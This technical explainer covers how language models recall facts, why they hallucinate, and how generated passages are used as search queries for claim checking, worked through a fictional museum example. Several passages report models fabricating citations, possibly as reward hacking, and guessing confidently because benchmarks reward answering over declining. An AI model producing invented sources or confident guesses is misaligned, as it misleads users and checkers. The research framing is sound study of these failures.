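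They also estimated the gain from selecting among samples. Choosing only samples that stated some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. These gains of about three points require a web search for every intermediate fact, so a claim checker that can search the web would usually do better to look up the claim itself.

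### Where the gains shrink

Letting a model think before it answers helps more than making it think longer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered 45% of the questions correctly when it was forced to skip its thinking and 60% when it was allowed to think. Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised accuracy by only one more percentage point.

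*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports tests of 14 models at different lengths of thinking. For most of them, longer thinking did not consistently raise accuracy, and it often led to more wrong answers. The same OpenAI model gave wrong answers to an additional 25% of SimpleQA questions at its longest setting. It had declined to answer 95% of those questions when it thought for less time. Text that helps a model recall a fact can also make a guess look like a remembered fact. In one case, the model guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended "fairly sure".

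The gains are smaller for rare subjects too. In a method called RECITE, a model writes out relevant passages from memory before it answers, similar to what a claim checker does with a generated passage. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared RECITE with direct answers on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Smaller model, direct | Smaller model, RECITE | Larger model, direct | Larger model, RECITE |
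|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51.6% | 57.4% | 50.9% | 58.5% |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 18.0% | 19.8% | 19.6% | 21.5% |

RECITE corrected a net 12% to 15% of the questions the models had got wrong on TriviaQA, and about 2% of those on PopQA. The prompts also contained up to ten related facts from a search, with the answers removed, so the models were not working entirely from memory. Both models are small and probably never stored many of the PopQA facts, so a larger model would have more to recall.

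Training a model to recall better shows a similar pattern. Ma and Hewitt rewarded the OpenAI model for correct trivia answers, and its TriviaQA score rose from 60% to 70%. Its score on SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder for it, rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some errors arise at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. Part of the gain comes from the token acting as a hint, since "P" suggests Paris to anyone looking for an Olympic host city. But when the researchers compared correct and incorrect openings to which the models had given about equal probability, the models continued the correct one more confidently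 in 60% to 67% of cases.

The models rarely found the right opening on their own. One of them tried 36 possible first characters, but this helped little because it usually remained more confident in its own wrong start. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing among openings will need evidence from outside the model, such as search results.

Pasting in the claim that the museum was founded in 1962 shows the model that year before it writes anything, much like supplying the start of its answer. When Sok and colleagues supplied a wrong first token, the models dropped their original answer about as often as they did after a correct one. They put the token in the answer rather than the question, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason for developers to ask "When was the museum founded?" instead of pasting in the claim.

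### Do the largest models already store nearly everything?

WikiProfile's figure of 95% to 98% seems to conflict with the limits on what weights can hold. Rough arithmetic removes most of the conflict. The FEVER benchmark's store contains the opening sections of about 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. Suppose that each holds 20 facts, that a fact takes 100 bits, and that a model stores 2 bits per parameter:

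$$\frac{5.4\times10^{6}\times 20\times 100}{2} = 5.4\times10^{9} \text{ parameters}$$

That is about half a percent of a trillion-parameter model. At 0.05 bits per parameter, the much lower rate that Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments imply for facts among large amounts of junk text, the same facts would take up about a fifth of the model. A large model can therefore store almost all of this material and still lack room for most of what is on the web.

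Calderon and colleagues wanted to measure encoding even in small models, so they chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, a source that developers tend to favour in training, and dropped any fact for which a web search found several possible answers. The results for even the least-read pages in this sample are therefore a poor guide to how well a model recalls facts about a museum that appears only on a town website and in a regional guidebook.

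The most obscure questions in Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes are a better guide. Versions of GPT-5.5 answered 67% to 72% of the sixth-tier questions, and the best scores in the seventh tier were about 22% to 28%. Many of these questions are about subjects with a Wikipedia page, but they often ask for a founding year, which for a small town may appear in one sentence of a history section.

A model can fail these questions even when the facts are stored in its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the sixth-tier questions without thinking and 46.4% with it, so it had probably stored many facts that it could not state directly. GPT-5.5 gained only two points in the same tier. The average gain from thinking disappears in the seventh tier, which is what we would expect if most of those facts were never stored. Running WikiProfile's encoding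 test on Li's questions would show how many were stored.

For the strongest models, "nearly all encoded" is thus a reasonable description of the facts in the openings of Wikipedia articles, but not of everything online.

### The Eiffel Tower, the museum and the fire

When asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened, a strong model will answer 1889 without writing anything first. Writing a paragraph beforehand makes the answer slower and more expensive and will almost never change it.

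Whether writing first helps with the museum's founding date depends on what the weights hold. If they hold 1958 and the model can state it at once, writing adds nothing. If they hold it but a short question doesn't bring it out, a passage about the town, the building and its earlier use has a fair chance of bringing it out. WikiProfile's recovery rate of 40% to 65% is probably an upper estimate for this case, because its facts appear in far more training documents than the museum's date does. If the weights don't hold the date, the model either declines to give one or writes a plausible year, and longer writing makes the plausible year more likely. The developer sees a fluent paragraph whether the model recalled the year or guessed it.

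So it is worth asking for related facts first and the date last, preferably from a large model trained to think. The answer is a better-informed guess and still needs a source.

A model trained before the fire of November 2026 cannot recall it, even if it first writes filler or related facts. The related facts may even mislead it. If the model describes the museum's galleries and opening hours as they were before the fire, it will probably conclude that the museum is still open.

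## Why models invent passages, and how to tell

A model that can't recall when the museum in Harsk opened will often give a year anyway. The harm depends on what the passage gets wrong, and some errors are much easier to detect than others.

### False, unsupported, or about something else

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as the converted lighthouse in the passage about Harsk. An unsupported passage is one for which nobody has found a source. It may still be true, for example if it gives a detail that only an old guidebook records.

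A passage can also give accurate facts about the wrong subject. Asked about Harsk, a model may describe the maritime museum of a neighbouring port and give that museum's true founding year. A checker who looked up the year but ignored the name would find no error.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a broader use of "hallucination" that covers any statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt. In that sense, a lucky guess of 1958 is also a hallucination. The guess is true but useless as evidence, because the model could as easily have written 1961.

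*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) classified 40,840 citations that open models produced. It counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. An automatic lookup in five indexes of publications and court cases confirmed 22% of the citations, labelled 43% fabricated and left 35% unverifiable. The lookup agreed with a human checker on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish works that don't exist from works the indexes don't cover. An "unsupported" label can therefore reflect gaps in the search as well as problems with the passage.

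### Facts that appear once in the training data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave a statistical reason why language models invent facts. They distinguish systematic facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic, from arbitrary facts that a model can learn only by seeing them, such as a birthday or a museum's founding year.

Their argument applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text, and training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

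The argument also uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday is missing from the data. A calibrated model writes about such people just as often, and guesses the date correctly about once in 365 attempts.

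Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended this to models that answer questions and may decline. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday), and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration. With sr at 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The theorem shows that some calibrated model can come close to this floor.

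The theorem sets no floor for the museum's founding year, because that fact appears in two documents. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places but which models still invent. They suggest limited model capacity as one cause. The theorem does not cover the fire either, because the mathematics assumes an unchanging world in which future questions resemble the training data.

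In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The exact relationship changed with the type and size of model, so counts of the training data alone do not determine a model's hallucination rate.

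Two theoretical papers limit the 2023 result. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes uninformative for a large enough corpus unless we also assume that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucination as rare as we like. For the museum, that would require more documents about Harsk, which nobody has written.

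### Why models guess instead of declining

A model can get below the floor by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others would never hallucinate. They argue that later training could teach models to decline, but that the usual tests reward guessing.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score:

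$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. The table gives the expected score for three levels of certainty, including a blind guess at a year within a century.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more certain than | 1% certain | 50% certain | 80% certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.98 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.96 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
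| 9 | 90% | −8.90 | −4.00 | −1.00 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a blind guess scores better on average than declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), shows the effect on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini.

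Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account in *Incentives or Ontology?* They argue that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, must always continue the text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, so only an outside check can stop hallucination. Their check compares each answer with a formal database and blocks any that fail, and in their tests it let no false answer through. But GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without any outside check, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a transformer cannot detect a missing fact. Their remedy also requires a database that already contains the fact, and anyone with such a database about Harsk would not need a generated passage.

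A more practical objection is that models often don't adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that set this penalty between 1 and 100 points, and they almost never declined to answer. The four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored better by never answering. Better scoring would therefore have to change how developers train models, since stating the penalty in the prompt is a weak substitute. Training has had mixed results so far. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models trained for one fixed penalty learned to decline fairly well, but a single model trained to follow any stated penalty responded weakly.

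Naboulsi tested the incentive account more directly. On questions about obscure but real works, models that had only learned to predict text fabricated a citation in 4.8% of responses, while fully trained models did so in 56.7%. Part of the gap is because the text-prediction models rarely cite anything. In models with later training, asking for at least two citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% across all questions. Naboulsi concludes that rewards for text that looks well sourced may be the cause, but that simply following the request would produce the same numbers. Either way, a developer should not ask for a passage "with sources" from a model that cannot search.

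### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both abilities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it from 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it that declining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). Three measures follow:

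$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It failed to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

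The table shows this result alongside two from 2025, with the wrong answers calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. The 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
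| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it gave at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's number. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can hold few specialist facts, has a rate of 8%.

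A model can recall more facts when it has more capacity and better training data. To decline to answer when it lacks a fact, it needs some internal signal that the fact is missing and training to act on that signal. Having one ability doesn't guarantee the other. Accuracy matters more for questions about the Eiffel Tower, but the hallucination rate matters more for the museum in Harsk, because the model may well not have learned the answer.

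A developer can test whether a model admits ignorance by asking it about invented names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 made-up species of microbe and allowed the answer "NA". The models invented a classification in 34% of cases, with individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. The small GPT-5-nano did slightly better than GPT-5. A dozen fictional museums would make a similar test for claims about museums. Real niche subjects would be a harder test, because a model may have learned misleading fragments about them.

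### Sampling several passages and comparing them

When asked a question again, a model tends to repeat an answer it remembers and change one it guessed. Kalai and colleagues used this in their 2026 study, where each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The figures for wrong answers below are accuracy minus net score.

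| Model | Right, before and after the test | Wrong, before and after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The test removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. It requires three model calls instead of one and loses some correct answers. Most of the remaining errors are ones the model made twice. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) explains that better-calibrated confidence would not remove such errors either, because what the model has stored about the world is itself wrong.

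For longer passages, the developer should compare individual details, such as years and names, because two passages can have a similar tone but differ on an important date.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model for its confidence level adds only a few words to the output, but the benchmark results above show the limits of this approach on specialist facts. The prompt in that benchmark already tells models to answer only when confident, yet the most knowledgeable model still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it did not get right.

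The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to decline when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, the open model Gemma 3 declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

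A model's confidence may be accurate on average and still not show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut that to 5% by dropping the least confident answers, a developer would have to discard 52% of the correct ones. Confidence is even less useful when a model has learned a wrong date and gives it consistently, because it will report high confidence in that date.

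### Reading the model's internal states

While a model writes, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the numbers contain information about errors that the model's stated confidence lacks.

A probe takes almost no extra computation to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also requires a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong, and the set must include wrong ones. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that a detector cannot work if it learns only from correct examples.

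The same paper describes internal signals as predictive on average, but they may not be predictive for rare names. The training data for a probe trained on famous people and capital cities includes few internal states like the one that "Harsk" produces, so the developer should first test the probe on niche facts with known answers. The probe will probably also miss a false date that the model learned from its training data, because recalling a false fact may produce signals much like those produced by recalling a true one.

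### Checking names and dates by search

Search is the best defence against a model that is consistently wrong, because search results can contradict the model, while the other checks rely on it. The developer extracts the names and dates from the passage and looks for a page that gives them together. This also exposes a passage about the wrong museum.

Checking each detail takes at least one search and something to read the results. After the simple index lookup performed poorly, Naboulsi gave a language model web access and had it re-examine the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed. When the model's searches worked badly, it failed to confirm real works, which biased its verdicts towards "fabricated". A failed search for a niche fact is therefore a reason to answer "not enough evidence", but not to call the passage false. Searches can also return an error that several websites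 have copied.

### Ten passages about the museum

Suppose a developer wants to check the claim that the Harsk Maritime Museum was founded in 1962. The developer samples ten short passages from a model on when and where the museum opened, leaving 1962 out of the prompt so that the model cannot copy it.

| Number of passages | Year | Building | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1958 | customs house | true |
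| 2 | 1962 | lighthouse | false |
| 1 | 1949 | fish warehouse | false |
| 1 | 1971 | none named | false |
| 1 | 1934 | rope works in Velby | true of a museum in another town |
| 1 | none | none named | the model declined |

The developer cannot see the last column. Matching the town's name removes the Velby passage, and eight dated passages remain. Their disagreement can be expressed as entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of passages that give year $i$:

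$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.5\times1 + 0.25\times2 + 2\times0.125\times3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

Full agreement would give 0 bits and eight different years would give 3. The model is unsure, but it isn't guessing blindly. If it picked years at random from a century, at least four of its eight answers would match only about once in 14,000 tries. Real guesses cluster on typical years, so chance agreement is more likely than that, but 1958 is still worth checking.

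There is not yet enough evidence for a verdict. If four in eight is a fair estimate of the chance that 1958 is right, answering breaks even on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and loses a point when it is 3. The developer therefore searches for "Harsk", "customs house" and "1958" together, finds the museum's own page, and uses it to refute the claim. If the search had found nothing, the right answer would have been "not enough evidence", even though the most common passage was true.

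Suppose a tourist brochure misprinted the year as 1962 and a few websites in the training data copied the error. All ten passages may then give 1962. The entropy is 0, the model's reported confidence is high, and a probe may detect nothing unusual. Only a search can correct the error, and only if it finds the museum's page and not just copies of the brochure.

The claim about the fire leads to the same false agreement, because all ten passages from a model whose cutoff predates the fire will describe the museum as open. The developer should compare the claim's date with the cutoff before sampling.

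## Turning a generated passage into a search query

In the last example, the developer picked three details out of ten passages and searched for them together. HyDE and Query2doc search with the generated passage, including both its true and false details, without anyone reading it first. Whether the search still finds the right page depends largely on how much weight the original claim keeps in the query.

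### Short claims and long documents

The claim "The Harsk Maritime Museum was founded in 1962" has eight words, while the museum's own page may have five hundred and say the museum "opened its doors" without using the word "founded". Keyword search can then match little more than "Harsk", "maritime" and "museum". A dense retriever can connect "founded" with "opened", but it has to place one sentence close to a long page that also covers ship models, ticket prices and the café.

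Developers usually train the retriever on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. The best-known collection of these pairs is MS MARCO, which consists of web searches. Most subjects have no such collection, and Gao and colleagues designed HyDE for those cases. A language model turns the question into text that resembles a document, so the retriever only has to compare documents with documents, which it can learn from unlabelled text.

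### HyDE

A developer using HyDE first gives the model the claim and an instruction suited to the documents being searched. For SciFact, Gao and colleagues asked for "a scientific paper passage to support/refute the claim". The model may take either side, but this does little harm to the search because a paper that refutes a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it. Yoon and colleagues adapted the instruction to other benchmarks, asking for a Wikipedia passage for FEVER and a fact-checking article for AVeriTeC.

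The model writes $N$ passages, with enough randomness in its choice of words that they differ. A dense retriever $f$ then turns each passage $\hat d_k$ and the claim $q$ into vectors, and the system averages them:

$$\mathbf v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\,f(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat d_k)\right]$$

The search returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with $\mathbf v$, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Gao and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 to write the passages and Contriever, a retriever trained on unlabelled text, to search for documents.

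Averaging in more generated passages reduces the claim's weight in the search query. Yoon and colleagues generated one passage, which gives the claim half the weight. In *Revisiting BM25 Feedback Models using HyDE*, Jedidi and Lin (2026) generated eight passages of up to 512 tokens each, which would give the claim one-ninth of the weight in a plain average.

### Query2doc

The *Query2doc* prompt begins "Write a passage that answers the given query:" and continues with four example questions and passages from MS MARCO. The model writes a single passage $d'$ of at most 128 tokens, and the software puts five copies of the question in front of it:

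$$q^{+} = \text{concat}(\underbrace{q,\,\ldots,\,q}_{5\text{ copies}},\,d')$$

BM25 then searches with this text. Its formula adds up a score for every word in the query, so each word of the question counts five times. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) also uses five copies of the question, to make up for the length of what the model writes.

Searching with both the question and the generated passage works better than searching with either alone. On a set of web-search questions from 2019, BM25 reached an NDCG@10 of 51.2 out of 100 with the question alone, 48.7 with the passage alone, and 66.2 with both. The passage supplies words that the question lacks, and the question keeps the search on topic.

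The table gives the original results for both methods, again as NDCG@10. The researchers tested the methods separately, so each method's result is comparable only with the row above it.

| Search | Web search 2019 | Web search 2020 | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, question or claim alone | 44.5 | 42.1 | 64.9 |
| Contriever with HyDE | 61.3 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| BM25, question or claim alone | 51.2 | 47.7 | 66.5 |
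| BM25 with Query2doc | 66.2 | 62.9 | 68.6 |

The gains on web searches were 15 to 17 points, but on SciFact they were only 4.2 and 2.1. SciFact's claims are full sentences that already use the vocabulary of the papers, so a generated passage probably adds less. The web-search sets are also small, with 43 questions in 2019 and 54 in 2020.

Larger language models wrote more useful passages. On the 2019 questions, Query2doc raised BM25's score by less than one point with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and by 18 points with GPT-4. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and found similar gains, from 50.6 to 69.0 on the 2019 questions and from 67.9 to 71.2 on SciFact.

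Query2doc can also be used with a dense retriever, which reads the question and the generated passage as one text. This lowered the SciFact scores of two strong retrievers by 2.9 points each. Query2doc suggests that the drop may come from a mismatch between the web data used for training and the scientific claims in the test.

Adding a generated passage to the query also makes search slower. In the Query2doc tests, a BM25 search with the question alone took 16 milliseconds. The longer query took 177 milliseconds, and the language model first needed more than two seconds to write the passage.

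### Why a partly false passage can still find the right page

The search returns only real documents, so Gao and colleagues just needed the passage to resemble a relevant one. A false passage about a museum's history still has the form and vocabulary of a true one. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes an entry in a biomedical question-answering contest, gives the same reason for using HyDE: even an incorrect answer is closer in language and concepts to the relevant documents than the question is.

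Gao and colleagues also expected the retriever to discard some of the errors. A vector of several hundred numbers cannot record every detail of a passage, so they hoped it would keep the subject and lose the invented details.

Errors in a generated passage can be harmless, as two Query2doc examples show. Asked for the fax number of a Marriott hotel in Trumbull, Connecticut, the model invented one. A number that appears in no document adds nothing to any document's BM25 score, and the hotel's name still matches the right page. In the other example, the model correctly named the theme song of the television series *Monk* and its singer but was off by a year on when the song became the theme. The correct names were still enough to match the right page.

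The error about Harsk is different because "lighthouse" is a real word that appears on many pages about other places. Compression into a vector may not help much either. Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the search results, but not how much false detail the vectors lost. A vector that loses "lighthouse" may also lose "Harsk", since dense retrievers have trouble with rare names. Query2doc raises a related objection, that HyDE assumes the generated passage and the real document mean the same thing in different words, which is not true of every query.

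### The lighthouse in a keyword search

Take a new store of one million documents, in which "Harsk" occurs in 12, "museum" in 40,000 and "lighthouse" in 3,000. This time the weights use natural logarithms, which changes the scale but not the ranking:

$$\ln\frac{10^6}{12}\approx 11.33 \qquad \ln\frac{10^6}{40{,}000}\approx 3.22 \qquad \ln\frac{10^6}{3{,}000}\approx 5.81$$

The model writes that the museum occupies a converted lighthouse. The museum's own page contains "Harsk" and "museum". A page about a lighthouse museum on another coast contains "museum" and "lighthouse". With five copies of the claim and one mention of "lighthouse" from the passage, the scores are:

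$$\text{Harsk page: } 5\times(11.33+3.22)=72.75 \qquad \text{lighthouse museum: } 5\times3.22+5.81=21.91$$

The right page ranks first by a wide margin. Now suppose that the system took the claim from the middle of an article, where it reads "The museum was founded in 1962". The word "Harsk" is no longer in the query, and the model may still guess at a lighthouse:

$$\text{Harsk page: } 5\times3.22=16.10 \qquad \text{lighthouse museum: } 5\times3.22+5.81=21.91$$

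The wrong page now ranks first. This is query drift, in which expansion text pulls a search away from the query's subject. The claim was already a poor query, since without the passage both pages would have scored 16.10, along with thousands of others. The passage made the ranking worse by raising the scores of pages about lighthouses. A developer can prevent this by adding the missing name to the claim, using the rest of the article, before generating the passage.

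The calculation simplifies BM25. It assumes that each matching word occurs once on a page of average length, so the word's full weight counts once. It leaves out the rest of the passage, where any further mention of "Harsk" would widen the right page's lead in the first case. It also leaves out "maritime", "founded" and "1962". The year could matter, because Query2doc repeats the claim five times, including its errors. If "1962" occurs in 10,000 documents, a lighthouse museum that opened in 1962 gains another 23 points, but it still scores only about 45, well below the Harsk page.

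Under the same assumptions, with five copies of a claim that names Harsk, the name adds 56.65 points to the right page's score. To mislead the search, the passage would need ten false words as rare as "lighthouse", all of them on the wrong page and none on the right one. With a single copy of the claim, two such words would be enough, and a passage of 128 tokens could easily contain two.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, found that query expansion in real searches generally helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the model could not answer the question on its own.

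### The lighthouse in a dense search

A dense retriever gives no separate weight to the word "Harsk", so the developer can only adjust how much the claim and the passage each contribute to the query vector. Let $w$ be the passage's share. Because an inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products, a page's score is:

$$s = (1-w)\,s_{\text{claim}} + w\,s_{\text{passage}}$$

Suppose the two pages have the following similarities to the claim and to the passage about the converted lighthouse. The numbers are invented but plausible.

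| Page | Similarity to the claim | Similarity to the passage | Score, equal shares | Score, passage share of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsk museum | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| Lighthouse museum elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.550 |

Searching with the claim alone would have found the right page. Averaging the claim and passage vectors equally, as HyDE does with one passage, puts the wrong page first. Reducing the passage's weight to a quarter puts the right page first again, and the two pages tie at about 0.29.

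Generating more passages can reduce the problem or make it worse. If eight passages all describe a lighthouse, they make up eight-ninths of the average, and the wrong page outscores the right one by 0.678 to 0.467. If the passages disagree, as the ten in the last section did, details that only one or two of them mention have less effect on the average. HyDE therefore works better when the model's guesses vary than when it makes the same error every time.

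In practice the developer doesn't know which page is right for each claim, so they have to choose one share for all claims, preferably by testing different shares on claims with known evidence.

*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi and Lin, 2026) compared two settings on real benchmarks, scored by NDCG@20. Both used Contriever and eight passages written by Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One used HyDE's equal average, and the other gave the query a weight of 0.4 and the passages a combined weight of 0.6.

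| Benchmark | Query alone | Equal average | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 66.0 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| Climate-FEVER (claims about climate) | 17.6 | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Signal-1M (finding tweets) | 20.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 |
| Mean of 13 benchmarks | 30.4 | 32.7 | 37.1 |

On SciFact, the same eight passages lowered the score under the equal average and raised it when the query had more weight. A developer who had tried only the equal average might have concluded that generated passages were useless for scientific claims. Even with the heavier weight on the query, the passages still hurt the search for tweets. That weighting would not have fixed the Harsk example either, where weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the lighthouse museum a score of 0.62 and the right page 0.51.

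### Rocchio's formula

In 1971, J. J. Rocchio published a formula for improving a query by adding weighted words from documents that a first search had returned. If nobody has checked those documents, the method assumes that the top few are relevant. In *Revisiting BM25 Feedback Models using HyDE*, Jedidi and Lin kept the formula but replaced the retrieved documents with passages written by a language model.

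Their procedure for BM25 starts with eight generated passages. The software discards any word that occurs in 10% or more of the documents in the store, then ranks the remaining words by how often they occur across the eight passages, adjusted for length. It keeps at most 128 of them. The weight of a word $t$ in the new query is:

$$w_t = \alpha\, f(q)[t] + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\hat d_i)[t]$$

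$f(q)[t]$ is the word's adjusted frequency in the original query, and $f(\hat d_i)[t]$ is its adjusted frequency in the $i$-th passage. Jedidi and Lin used the standard settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the query gets 1/1.75, or 57%, of the combined weight regardless of the number of passages. In Query2doc, the query's share depends on its length relative to the passage. Five copies of a ten-word claim make up a third of the text when the passage has 100 words, and a shorter claim makes up less.

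The formula was tested on 14 datasets, five from web search and nine from the BEIR benchmark, which includes SciFact. The average Recall@20 scores look low partly because some questions have far more than 20 relevant documents. The passages in this table came from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters.

| Query given to BM25 | Mean of 14 datasets | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Original query alone | 28.8 | 85.2 |
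| Rocchio with eight retrieved documents | 30.4 | 87.4 |
| One copy of the query joined to eight passages | 29.5 | 91.8 |
| Query2doc | 32.7 | 87.7 |
| Equal average of the query and eight passages | 32.5 | 91.5 |
| Rocchio with eight passages | 34.7 | 91.9 |

Joining the query to eight passages gained 0.7 points on average over BM25 alone, while Rocchio's formula gained 5.9 points from the same passages. The rows in between suggest why. The equal average gained 3.0 points more than plain joining, and differs from it mainly in discarding common and infrequent words. Rocchio's formula also gives the query more weight, which added another 2.2 points.

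On SciFact, by contrast, generated passages raised recall by more than six points, but the choice of weighting hardly mattered. Plain joining scored 91.8 and Rocchio's formula 91.9, and with 300 test claims, that gap is smaller than the effect of one claim. Results were similar with the study's two other language models, where Rocchio's formula scored 90.5 and 90.9. A strong dense retriever reached 92.4 with the claim alone, so a developer who has one may not need the passages.

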